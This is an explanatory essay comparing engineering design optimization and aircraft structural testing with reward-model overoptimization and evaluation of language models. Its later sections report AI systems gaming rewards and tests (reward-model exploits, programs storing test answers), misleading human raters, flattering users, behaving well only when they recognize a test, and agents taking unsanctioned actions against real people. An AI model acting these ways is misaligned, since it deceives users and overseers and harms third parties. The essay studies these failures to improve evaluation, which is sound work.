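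A follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives a scale for such losses. The top is the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and the bottom is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase scores slightly below the top, while an agent that undoes most of what people have built scores close to the bottom. The policies in *Catastrophic Goodhart* merely fail to improve on the reference policy, so they need not be catastrophic in this sense.

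Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a KL penalty strength with which the agent does better than harmless, uninformed behavior. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that strength, and a developer who sets it in advance can't know whether it is right without checking the true objective.

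## Collecting new data where the optimizer goes

A limit on the search leaves the model's errors in place. Engineers who can still run their accurate simulator can correct those errors where they matter, by running it on the designs that the search proposes. They call the new runs *infill*. The procedure is a loop:

1. Fit a surrogate to all the simulator runs so far.
2. Search the surrogate for a promising design.
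3. Run the simulator on that design.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

Trust-region methods also rely on new simulator runs, but they keep each step close to the current design, while infill can add points anywhere in the design space.

Suppose a search for low stress uses a surrogate that predicts 220 megapascals for a wing whose simulated stress is 260. The search picks this wing because of the error, the new simulation reveals the error, and the refitted surrogate predicts higher stress for this wing and similar ones. If the surrogate instead predicts 260 for a wing whose simulated stress is 220, the error can remain because the search is unlikely to pick that wing for simulation. Infill at the predicted optimum therefore corrects errors that make designs look too good, but not errors that make them look too bad.

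### How the search can stall

*A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces* (Jones, 2001) compares seven ways of choosing the next run and shows that reasonable rules can fail on very simple functions. The most obvious rule is to always run the design predicted to be best. Suppose engineers simulate a wing's drag at sweep angles of 20, 25 and 30 degrees and get 95, 90 and 95. A parabola through these points has its minimum at 25 degrees, which they have already simulated. Another run there would return 90 again and leave the curve unchanged, so the search stops, even if the drag at 22 degrees is only 80.

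Engineers can often restart such a search by running designs slightly to either side of the apparent optimum, which gives the surrogate the right slope there. The search then usually reaches a local optimum but, like a trust-region search, may miss a better one. Jones cites a theorem by Törn and Žilinskas that a method is guaranteed to find the best value of any continuous function only if it eventually runs designs arbitrarily close to every possible design, which would take unlimited runs. In practice, a search should sometimes return to regions it has neglected.

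The surrogate must also be flexible enough to change shape as new data comes in. In one of Jones's examples, the true function has two valleys, but a parabola fitted to eight points has its minimum outside both. Each new run barely moves the parabola, so the search keeps returning nearly the same bad design.

### Expected improvement

Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) developed *efficient global optimization*, which weighs a design's prediction against its uncertainty. The surrogate is a Gaussian process that predicts a value ŷ with standard deviation s for each design. Let f_min be the lowest value simulated so far. If a new run returns Y, it improves on f_min by f_min − Y when that is positive, and by zero otherwise. Averaging this over a normal distribution for Y gives the *expected improvement*,

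EI = (f_min − ŷ)·Φ(u) + s·φ(u), with u = (f_min − ŷ)/s,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The formula gives a higher value to designs with better predictions and to designs with more uncertainty.

Suppose the best wing simulated so far has a stress of 230 megapascals, and engineers can afford one more run.

| Wing | Predicted stress | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 230 | Expected improvement | Prediction plus two standard deviations |
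|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 2 | 84% | 2.2 | 232 |
| B | 235 | 15 | 37% | 3.8 | 265 |

Wing A will probably be slightly better than the current best. Wing B will probably be worse than the current best but could be much better, so it has the higher expected improvement and engineers would simulate it. If they had to build one of the two without another run, they would choose A based on the cautious estimate in the last column.

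Jones and colleagues' method starts with about ten runs per design variable, then repeatedly runs the design with the highest expected improvement. It stops when that improvement falls below 1 percent of the best value. On four standard test functions with two to six variables, it stopped after 28 to 84 runs, with final errors of 0.1 to 1.9 percent. The six-variable function needed 121 runs to come within 1 percent. This stopping rule tends to stop too early because it counts the gain from only one more run and because the surrogate's estimated standard deviation is often slightly too small.

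That estimate can also be badly wrong. Jones gives the example of a sine wave that happens to be sampled only at its crests. Every run returns the same value, so the fitted surrogate is flat with zero uncertainty, and the expected improvement is zero everywhere. Jones recommends choosing several new designs per round, some aimed at small improvements and some at large ones, so that every round includes some exploration.

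### Infill in a power-module design

In the power module study mentioned earlier for its overoptimistic stress predictions, Yeh followed a simpler rule and ran the predicted optima. Power modules switch large currents in machines such as electric vehicles. Their chips sit on a ceramic plate with a copper layer on each side. As the module cools after soldering, its materials shrink by different amounts, which bends the module and strains its layers. A designer chooses three layer thicknesses and one of four ceramics to keep warpage, ceramic stress and solder strain low.

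One simulation took about 2.9 hours. Yeh simulated 60 designs, fitted the surrogates to 48 of them and kept 12 for testing. On the test designs, the surrogates accounted for 99 percent of the variance in warpage but only about 31 percent of the variance in ceramic stress. In cross-validation on the 48 training designs, the figure for ceramic stress had been 81 percent.

Yeh then searched the surrogates with several algorithms and simulated 13 of the resulting designs. Warpage predictions were off by only 0.5 percent on average. The table shows the ceramic stress results from the two best algorithms. A negative error means the surrogate predicted too little stress.

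| | Original data | After one infill round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training designs | 48 | 61 | 69 |
| Error at the best compromise designs | −16.5% and −13.4% | −1.2% and +2.5% | Not simulated |
| Error at the designs chosen for lowest stress | −26.3% and −26.0% | −10.3% and −10.4% | −9.8% and −9.6% |
| Predicted stress at those designs (megapascals) | 9.6 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Simulated stress at those designs | 13.0 and 12.9 | 13.0 and 13.0 | 12.9 and 12.9 |

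The best of the original 60 designs had a ceramic stress of 10.55 megapascals. The first search seemed to improve on this with a predicted stress of 9.6, but the simulator gave about 13. Prediction errors were concentrated at the edges of the design space, where training data were sparse and where the searches also ended. At least one layer was within 1 percent of a thickness limit in 82 percent of the designs proposed by one algorithm and 69 percent of those proposed by the other. The largest errors on the test designs occurred with thin ceramic and thick copper on both sides, a combination that only one training design had.

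The first infill round removed most of the error at the compromise designs and more than half of it at the lowest-stress designs. The second round changed very little. Infill did not lead to a better design for ceramic stress, since the lowest simulated stress of any proposed design was 12.86. For warpage, where the surrogate was accurate from the start, the search improved on the original data by about 5 percent.

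By the last round, the lowest stress the search found on the surrogate was 11.6 megapascals, although one of the original designs had a known stress of 10.55 megapascals. If 11.6 was the surrogate's true minimum, the surrogate must have overestimated that design's stress by at least 10 percent. Running only predicted optima leaves this kind of error uncorrected.

Yeh warns that the stress figures are only indicative, because the stress measure changes with the mesh. It averages the stress at calculation points within 0.1 millimeters of the ceramic's surface, and those points depend on the mesh. When Yeh repeated four simulations on a finer mesh, the stress changed by −16 to +15 percent, while warpage changed by at most 0.03 percent. The remaining error of about 10 percent may come partly from the mesh. If so, further infill would fit the surrogate more closely to a numerical artifact. Infill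 also can't correct the simulator, whose warpage predictions differed from measurements on real modules by 15 to 34 percent.

### Repeated rounds of preference collection

The closest equivalent to infill for a reward model is to collect preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports four rounds of this. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model labeled the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy, always from the same starting point, and optimized a policy against it with a very weak KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. Nearly all results combine eight runs with different random seeds.

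In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training the proxy on the data from all rounds worked best. Part of this gain came from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But a proxy trained only on the newest 1,000 did much better than the first round's proxy, so the choice of responses for the gold model to compare also mattered.

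The gains shrank with each round and mostly leveled off after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy's responses were far from those in the training data. This is expected because each round collects data on the previous policy's responses, and the next policy may produce different ones.

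The choice of starting policy made a large difference. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy's responses had become less varied, so training had a narrower range of responses to learn from. Starting from a mixture of older and newer policy weights improved the average but did not fix the worst runs. Engineers don't have this problem, because a bad proposal wastes one simulation and the next search can start anywhere. A developer who restarts also avoids the problem but loses what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

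The researchers also tried averaging the reward models from successive rounds, either their scores or their weights. This was no better than using the latest model when the reward models were small, but with larger ones, ensembles performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all the data.

### Training on deliberate exploits

Iterated training corrects an exploit only after a policy has found it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to find exploits beforehand. This adversary receives the reward

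R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. If R₁ is not above the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, the adversary receives a much lower reward. It therefore learns to write responses that the first model scores well and the second scores very badly.

The researchers keep only the responses for which R₁ − λR₂ is unusually high. They pair each with an ordinary response that has an above-average score, and label the ordinary one as better. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again, all without new human labels.

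Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. People judged the adversary's response worse in 100, 83 and 79 percent of the pairs they rated, respectively. The first model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Retraining made the reward models harder to exploit. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, a policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. But in a gold-reward experiment, the best score during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. The score on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed most of the change.

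This method also brought minimal further gain after two rounds, by which point the attack had stopped working. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. Training with two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the ordinary procedure.

A failed attack doesn't mean that the reward model has no exploits left, because the adversary can find only responses on which the two reward models disagree. The adversary would probably miss flaws like those Eisenstein and colleagues found, where every reward model in an ensemble favored lists or longer summaries.

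Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the adversary's responses (−0.70). This suggests that disagreement is more useful for finding exploits than as a penalty on every response, where it would mostly add noise.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels are expensive, so developers want to collect only the most useful ones. They can't apply the expected-improvement formula directly, because a preference label shows which of two responses is better but not by how much. Instead, they use rules that choose which pairs of responses to label.

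*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rules. For each prompt, a pool of 30 language models generates responses. An ensemble of small networks estimates each response's score and how uncertain that estimate is. A rule then selects one pair of responses, and a large language model judges the pair. Before the next batch, the ensemble trains on all the labels collected so far.

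Suppose the estimated scores of three responses are 3.0 ± 0.5 for A, 2.8 ± 0.5 for B and 0 ± 1 for C. A rule that selects the pair with the least predictable preference chooses A and B, because the probability that the judge prefers A to B could be from 31 to 77 percent. DeltaUCB, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, selects the pair with the largest plausible difference in score. It chooses A and C, whose scores could differ by as much as 4.5 points, even though the probability that the judge prefers A to C is at least 82 percent.

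The new rules produced better training data than the older ones for both reward models and policies. This data matched or beat existing datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. Melikidze and colleagues based the rules on earlier evidence that models learn more from pairs with a large gap in quality. Unlike infill, the rules aren't designed specifically to find responses that the reward model overrates.

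In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a much less favorable result for active selection when every response came from the policy in training. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, collecting new labels at each step. Their active rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With the weakest labeler, that model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.4 points with active selection and 12.4 points with random pairs, because some of the random-pair runs collapsed.

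Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and others might do better. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), active selection did beat random choice for a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. Training on 256,000 selected examples gave clearly better results than training on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million.

The size and variety of the pool may explain much of the difference. Thirty language models write responses of widely varying quality, which gives a good selection rule many options. Two random responses from the current policy already come from the region the optimizer has reached, where infill would collect data.

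### A simulation and a human label

Yeh's 23 additional simulations took just under 70 hours of computing time in total, and each returned values for warpage, stress and strain. A preference label may take a person only a few minutes, but it gives much less information.

Labels are also noisy. A computer simulation has no random error, as Jones and colleagues point out, so repeating a run gives the same result. But if two responses differ by 0.5 points in true reward, the usual formula implies that raters prefer the better one only 62 percent of the time, and it takes about 42 labels for the majority to be right with 95 percent probability. At two minutes per label, ranking that one pair takes nearly an hour and a half. Developers rarely need to rank a single pair this reliably, because a reward model combines evidence from many similar pairs. But if they keep the response or policy that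 won the most comparisons, part of its lead will be luck, so the data collected to correct the optimizer's curse is subject to it too. An engineer who keeps the best simulated design doesn't have this problem with its simulated score, because running the simulation again would give the same score.

Bias is harder to deal with than noise, because more labels don't reduce it. Models supplied all the new labels in the experiments with iterated training and with active selection by Melikidze and by Oh, so the results have the same weakness as other gold-reward experiments. AI judges can be least reliable on the responses that matter most here, those that exploit the reward model. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, people recognized the adversary's response as worse in 83 percent of pairs, but one large language model did so in only 24 percent. Labels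 from that language model would have left many of the exploits uncorrected.

The weakest labeler that Oh and colleagues used was a small reward model called DeBERTa. In the harmlessness tests, some policies won more than 90 percent of comparisons with their starting model, as scored by DeBERTa, while their accuracy on general benchmarks dropped by more than 10 points. Fresh labels on the current policy's responses didn't prevent the decline, because every label came from the same flawed source.

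Engineers face a version of this problem too, because as infill brings the surrogate closer to the simulator, the search begins to exploit the simulator's own errors. But a simulator's equations describe the same physics for every design, and engineers can measure the part they finally build. Human raters, by contrast, may judge familiar answers well and still be fooled by a new kind of answer that a policy has learned to write because it pleases them.

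## Testing the finished result on independent evidence

Infill runs improve the surrogate, but the search also uses them to choose its next design, so they can't serve as a final test. Engineers therefore test the chosen design on evidence that wasn't used to choose it. A search for light wings tends to pick one whose strength the simulator overestimates. Measurements in a test rig have errors too, but those errors didn't influence the choice, so they don't favor the chosen wing.

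A test can catch only the errors that it doesn't share with the simulator. Another run of a finite-element model would repeat that model's errors, so engineers also need physical tests.

### From coupons to a complete wing

U.S. transport aircraft must carry their limit loads without harmful permanent deformation and their ultimate loads without failure. Testing every critical loading condition is usually impractical, so manufacturers rely heavily on analysis. But under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014), finite-element models of complex structures count as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

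How much a manufacturer must test depends on how new the structure is. A new design concept typically needs tests up to ultimate load. A design that differs from an earlier one in rib spacing may need a few more tests. If a heavier version of an aircraft only needs thicker parts and larger fasteners, the earlier tests may be enough.

For composite parts, FAA guidance from 2009 describes a "building block" sequence of tests:

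1. **Coupons** are small samples of the material. Engineers break many of them to measure how much its strength varies.
2. **Elements and details** include joints and panels with holes. Their tests check the theory that predicts a part's strength from the coupon results.
3. **Subcomponents** are larger pieces, such as a section of a spar.
4. **Components**, such as a complete wing, show how the parts behave together under combined loads.

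Small specimens are cheap enough to test in large numbers, and a failure in one costs less than a failure in a complete wing. Matsumura, Haftka and Kim point out in *Contribution of Building-Block Test to Discover Unexpected Failure Modes* that the cause is also easier to isolate. In *Effects of structural tests on aircraft safety*, Acar, Haftka and colleagues take 50 coupon tests, 3 element tests and one certification test as the standard program. They found that changing the number of coupon and element tests had little effect on the structure's weight or its probability of failure.

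The final test can reveal errors that nobody allowed for. Matsumura and colleagues consider a designer who expects an error of at most 10 percent but calculates a stress of 80 when the true stress is 100. As in the bar example, this reduces the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.2. An ultimate-load test exposes the error at once, while an aircraft might fly for decades before it experiences such a load. When Matsumura and colleagues ignored unexpected errors in their simulations, the estimated probability of failure was too low by orders of magnitude.

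A single test specimen may be stronger than the average aircraft. To allow for this, a manufacturer that relies on tests alone for a metal part with no backup can raise the test load by 15 percent. Engineers calculate the loads they apply in a test, and those calculations may also be wrong. *CS 25.301 Loads*, a rule from the European aviation regulator EASA, therefore requires flight measurements to validate the load calculations unless the methods are already known to be reliable. For a language model, the corresponding check is whether the test prompts resemble what users ask.

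### The A380 wing

Airbus tested the wings of its A380 airliner in Toulouse in February 2006. According to the Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006), the wing ruptured between the engines at 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3 percent short of the required 1.5, with its tip bent upward by 24.3 feet. Airbus's head of engineering, quoted in HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*, said the rupture occurred between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load.

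Finite-element calculations had predicted the A380 wing's failure load to within 3 percent, which is accurate for such a complex structure. But AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error. If predictions have a standard deviation of 3 percent and the designer leaves no margin, a wing has a 50 percent chance of failing its test. Making it 5 percent stronger would reduce that chance to about 6 percent.

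The FAA's guidance, written later, requires a manufacturer to find the cause of any failure below ultimate load. Whether the manufacturer must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and how far the test validates its analysis. The co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company told Flight International that the wing test "will not be redone". According to FlightGlobal's *Airbus has to prove A380 wing is compliant after early 'rupture'*, Airbus planned to rely on structural analysis and production improvements instead. The journalist Max Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus had begun strengthening the wings on the production line while it redesigned the components, and that the European regulator had approved this approach.

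The evidence that the modified wing was strong enough therefore came from a calculation, though engineers had just compared the underlying model with a real rupture. Relying on a calculation is reasonable for a small change to a tested design. However, the rupture ended the test, so the test had shown only that the rest of the wing could carry about 1.45 times the limit load. Reinforcing one part can also shift load to neighboring parts, and the calculation had to account for that.

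A static test also reveals little about damage that develops over years of use. In June 2026, the European regulator ordered urgent inspections of 16 A380s because of cracks in wing spars (Reuters, *Airbus ordered to inspect some A380 jets over cracks in wings*).

### Planning the redesign before the test

A failed test does less damage to a project if the manufacturer has planned for it. *Accounting for future redesign to balance performance and development costs* (Villanueva, Haftka and Sankar, 2013) describes how to choose the safety margin and the rules for redesign together. Its example is a panel that shields a reusable launch vehicle from heat. The panel's inner face must stay below a certain temperature. A computer model predicts the temperature rise to within 12 percent, and a later test measures it to within 3 percent. Dividing the measured rise by the predicted one gives a correction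 factor for the model.

The company sets four numbers in advance: the initial margin, the smallest and largest corrected margins it will accept after the test, and the margin for a redesigned panel. Engineers add material if the corrected margin is too small and remove some if it is too large. Villanueva and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of these numbers and simulated 10,000 possible futures for each. They required an average probability of failure of at most 0.01 percent after any redesign.

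| | Lean first design | Conservative first design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial margin (kelvin) | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| Initial mass (kg per square meter) | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| Chance of redesign | 27% | About 8% |
| Average final mass (kg per square meter) | 25.2 | 25.2 |

Both plans lead to the same average mass, but the lean one requires a redesign more than three times as often, usually to add material. With the conservative plan, most redesigns remove weight. A company that starts conservatively and accepts a 27 percent chance of redesign can reduce the average mass to nearly 24.7.

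These results depend on the assumed size of the model's error. One plan was predicted to save 0.51 kilograms per square meter with a 20 percent chance of redesign. When Villanueva and colleagues simulated errors half as large as assumed, the chance of redesign fell to 0.3 percent and the saving fell to 0.09 kilograms per square meter.

Starting with a lean design can also be the better choice. In *Safety-margin-based design and redesign considering mixed epistemic model uncertainty*, Price, Balesdent and colleagues (2019) optimized a short beam while limiting the chance of redesign to 20 percent. Under the best plan, engineers add material if the test result is more than 0.89 standard deviations worse than predicted, and remove it if the result is more than 2.25 standard deviations better. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of adding material is 19 percent and the chance of removing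 it is 1 percent. Adding material increases the beam's cross-section by about 2 percent, and removing it reduces the cross-section by about 6.4 percent. In *Deciding Degree of Conservativeness in Initial Design Considering Risk of Future Redesign*, by Price, Kim and colleagues, the choice between a lean and a conservative start depended on how uncertain the later test was compared with the early model.

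Developers of language models could similarly write down, before the final evaluation, which results would lead them to release the policy, retrain it with a smaller KL budget, or retrain it with a larger one. But they have no reliable counterpart to the correction factor, which relies on the redesigned panel differing only slightly from the tested one. A retrained policy may have learned a different exploit, so each one needs its own evaluation.

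### Held-out reward models and reused tests

The easiest way to test a trained policy is to score its responses with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. The second model serves as the gold model does in a gold-reward experiment, and like the gold model, it is less reliable if it shares errors with the training reward model. Suppose a policy's score has risen by 3 points on the training reward model, but only 1 point is real. If the two models' errors are jointly normal with equal variance and a correlation of 0.56, as Afrin and Shihab's measurements imply, the second model will overstate the gain by 0.56 × 2 = 1.1 points on average. The measured gain would then be 2.1 points, about twice the real one.

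A test stops being independent once developers use it to choose between policies. Suppose they train 20 policies that each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and test each on the same 400 questions. The standard error of each score is 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average 54.7 percent, even though every policy's true accuracy is 50 percent. The developers have made the test part of the objective, so they need fresh questions to measure how good the chosen policy is.

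They can also limit how much they learn from each use of the test. With n questions and k versions, the probability that any version's measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most

2k·e^(−2nε²).

For 2,000 questions and a 5 percent probability, ε is 3.0 percentage points for one version and 4.1 points for 20. The formula holds if the developers fix all the versions before seeing any results. It also holds if they learn only whether each version passed and stop at the first pass, because only a failure leads to another version and there is just one possible sequence of 20 versions.

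If the developers see each exact score and use it to design the next version, every possible series of scores could lead to a different policy. With 2,001 possible scores per test, the twentieth policy could be any of up to 2,001¹⁹ policies. The same formula then gives an ε of about 19 points, which is too wide to be useful. This is a worst case. Developers rarely exploit a test so thoroughly, but an automated search might.

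Reusing a test after fixing the failures it found is less of a problem for wings than for AI models. Engineers can strengthen a wing where it broke and test it again, because withstanding the ultimate load is the requirement itself. A model's test questions are only a sample of what users will ask, so training it to answer the ones it got wrong may improve little else.

### Exact checks and human raters

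In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid a second reward model by checking answers directly. These checks are also incomplete. If a program fails on 1 percent of inputs, 50 random tests will miss the fault 61 percent of the time, and 300 tests will miss it 5 percent of the time. Training can make this worse, because a policy gets full reward for any program that passes. In the extreme case, the program stores the expected answers to the tests. Developers can catch this by running other tests kept out of training.

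In mathematics, a check of only the final answer accepts a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. A formal proof checker examines every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

For most other tasks, developers ask people to judge the results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how well this works after training with human feedback. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

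Wen and colleagues used models that are small by current standards and raters under time pressure, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Cheng and colleagues (2025) later found a related weakness in how people judge personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they had people discuss conflicts with a chatbot. Participants rated flattering responses higher in quality, although these responses made them less willing to repair the conflict. More time would have helped people find a bug in a program, but it probably wouldn't have changed this preference.

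### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company withdrew the update within days.

According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the update had gone through automated evaluations on fixed prompts, trials by expert testers, safety evaluations, and a comparison of the old and new versions with a small group of real users. In its review of the episode, OpenAI wrote that the automated evaluations "generally looked good" and that the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put the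 other results ahead of these testers' concerns.

The user trial was less independent of training than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the trial measured the same kind of rating. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and any preference for flattery would have raised both the training reward and the trial results. OpenAI also believes that the changes as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. None of the evaluations before release specifically measured sycophancy.

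The expert testers offered a different kind of evidence, but OpenAI had no number to weigh against the favorable metrics. The FAA's guidance is stricter for aircraft manufacturers, who must investigate whenever test results don't match the analysis, even if the structure survives the ultimate load. A similar rule for language models would require developers to explain the testers' doubts before release, even if the testers couldn't prove that the model was worse.

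The trial on a small group was a form of *staged release*, in which developers give a new version to more and more users while they watch for problems. It can reveal uses that the tests missed, but detecting rare problems requires a large group. If a model does serious harm in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of including no harmful ones. A trial would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and someone would still have to recognize the harm. A short trial can also miss harm that builds up over weeks, such as growing dependence on a flattering chatbot.

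Developers can at least withdraw a model quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, while Airbus expected to take months to modify the A380 wings it had delivered.

### Tests that the system can recognize

All of these tests rely on the object behaving the same way in the test as in use. That is a safe assumption for a wing, but a car's software can detect a test and change how the car runs. In 2015 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and how long the engine had run. The software let the emission controls work fully only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

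Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same good results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure for new cars.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognize the test. A language model could learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because test prompts often differ from real requests. This is a particular problem for evaluations of whether a model follows its intended goals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for such evaluations.

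Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real situations but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2 percent of them. A newer model that recognizes 95 percent of tests would appear twice as safe even if it behaved the same in real use. Evaluators can count how often a model mentions a test, but they can't correct the measured rate from this count alone, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention one and behave no differently.

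More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize as tests, but they can do real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents with open internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Evaluators can reduce this risk by replaying recorded requests in a closed copy of the real environment, although a model may notice where the copy differs. Monitoring a model in use is most like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, but it detects harm only after the harm has reached someone.
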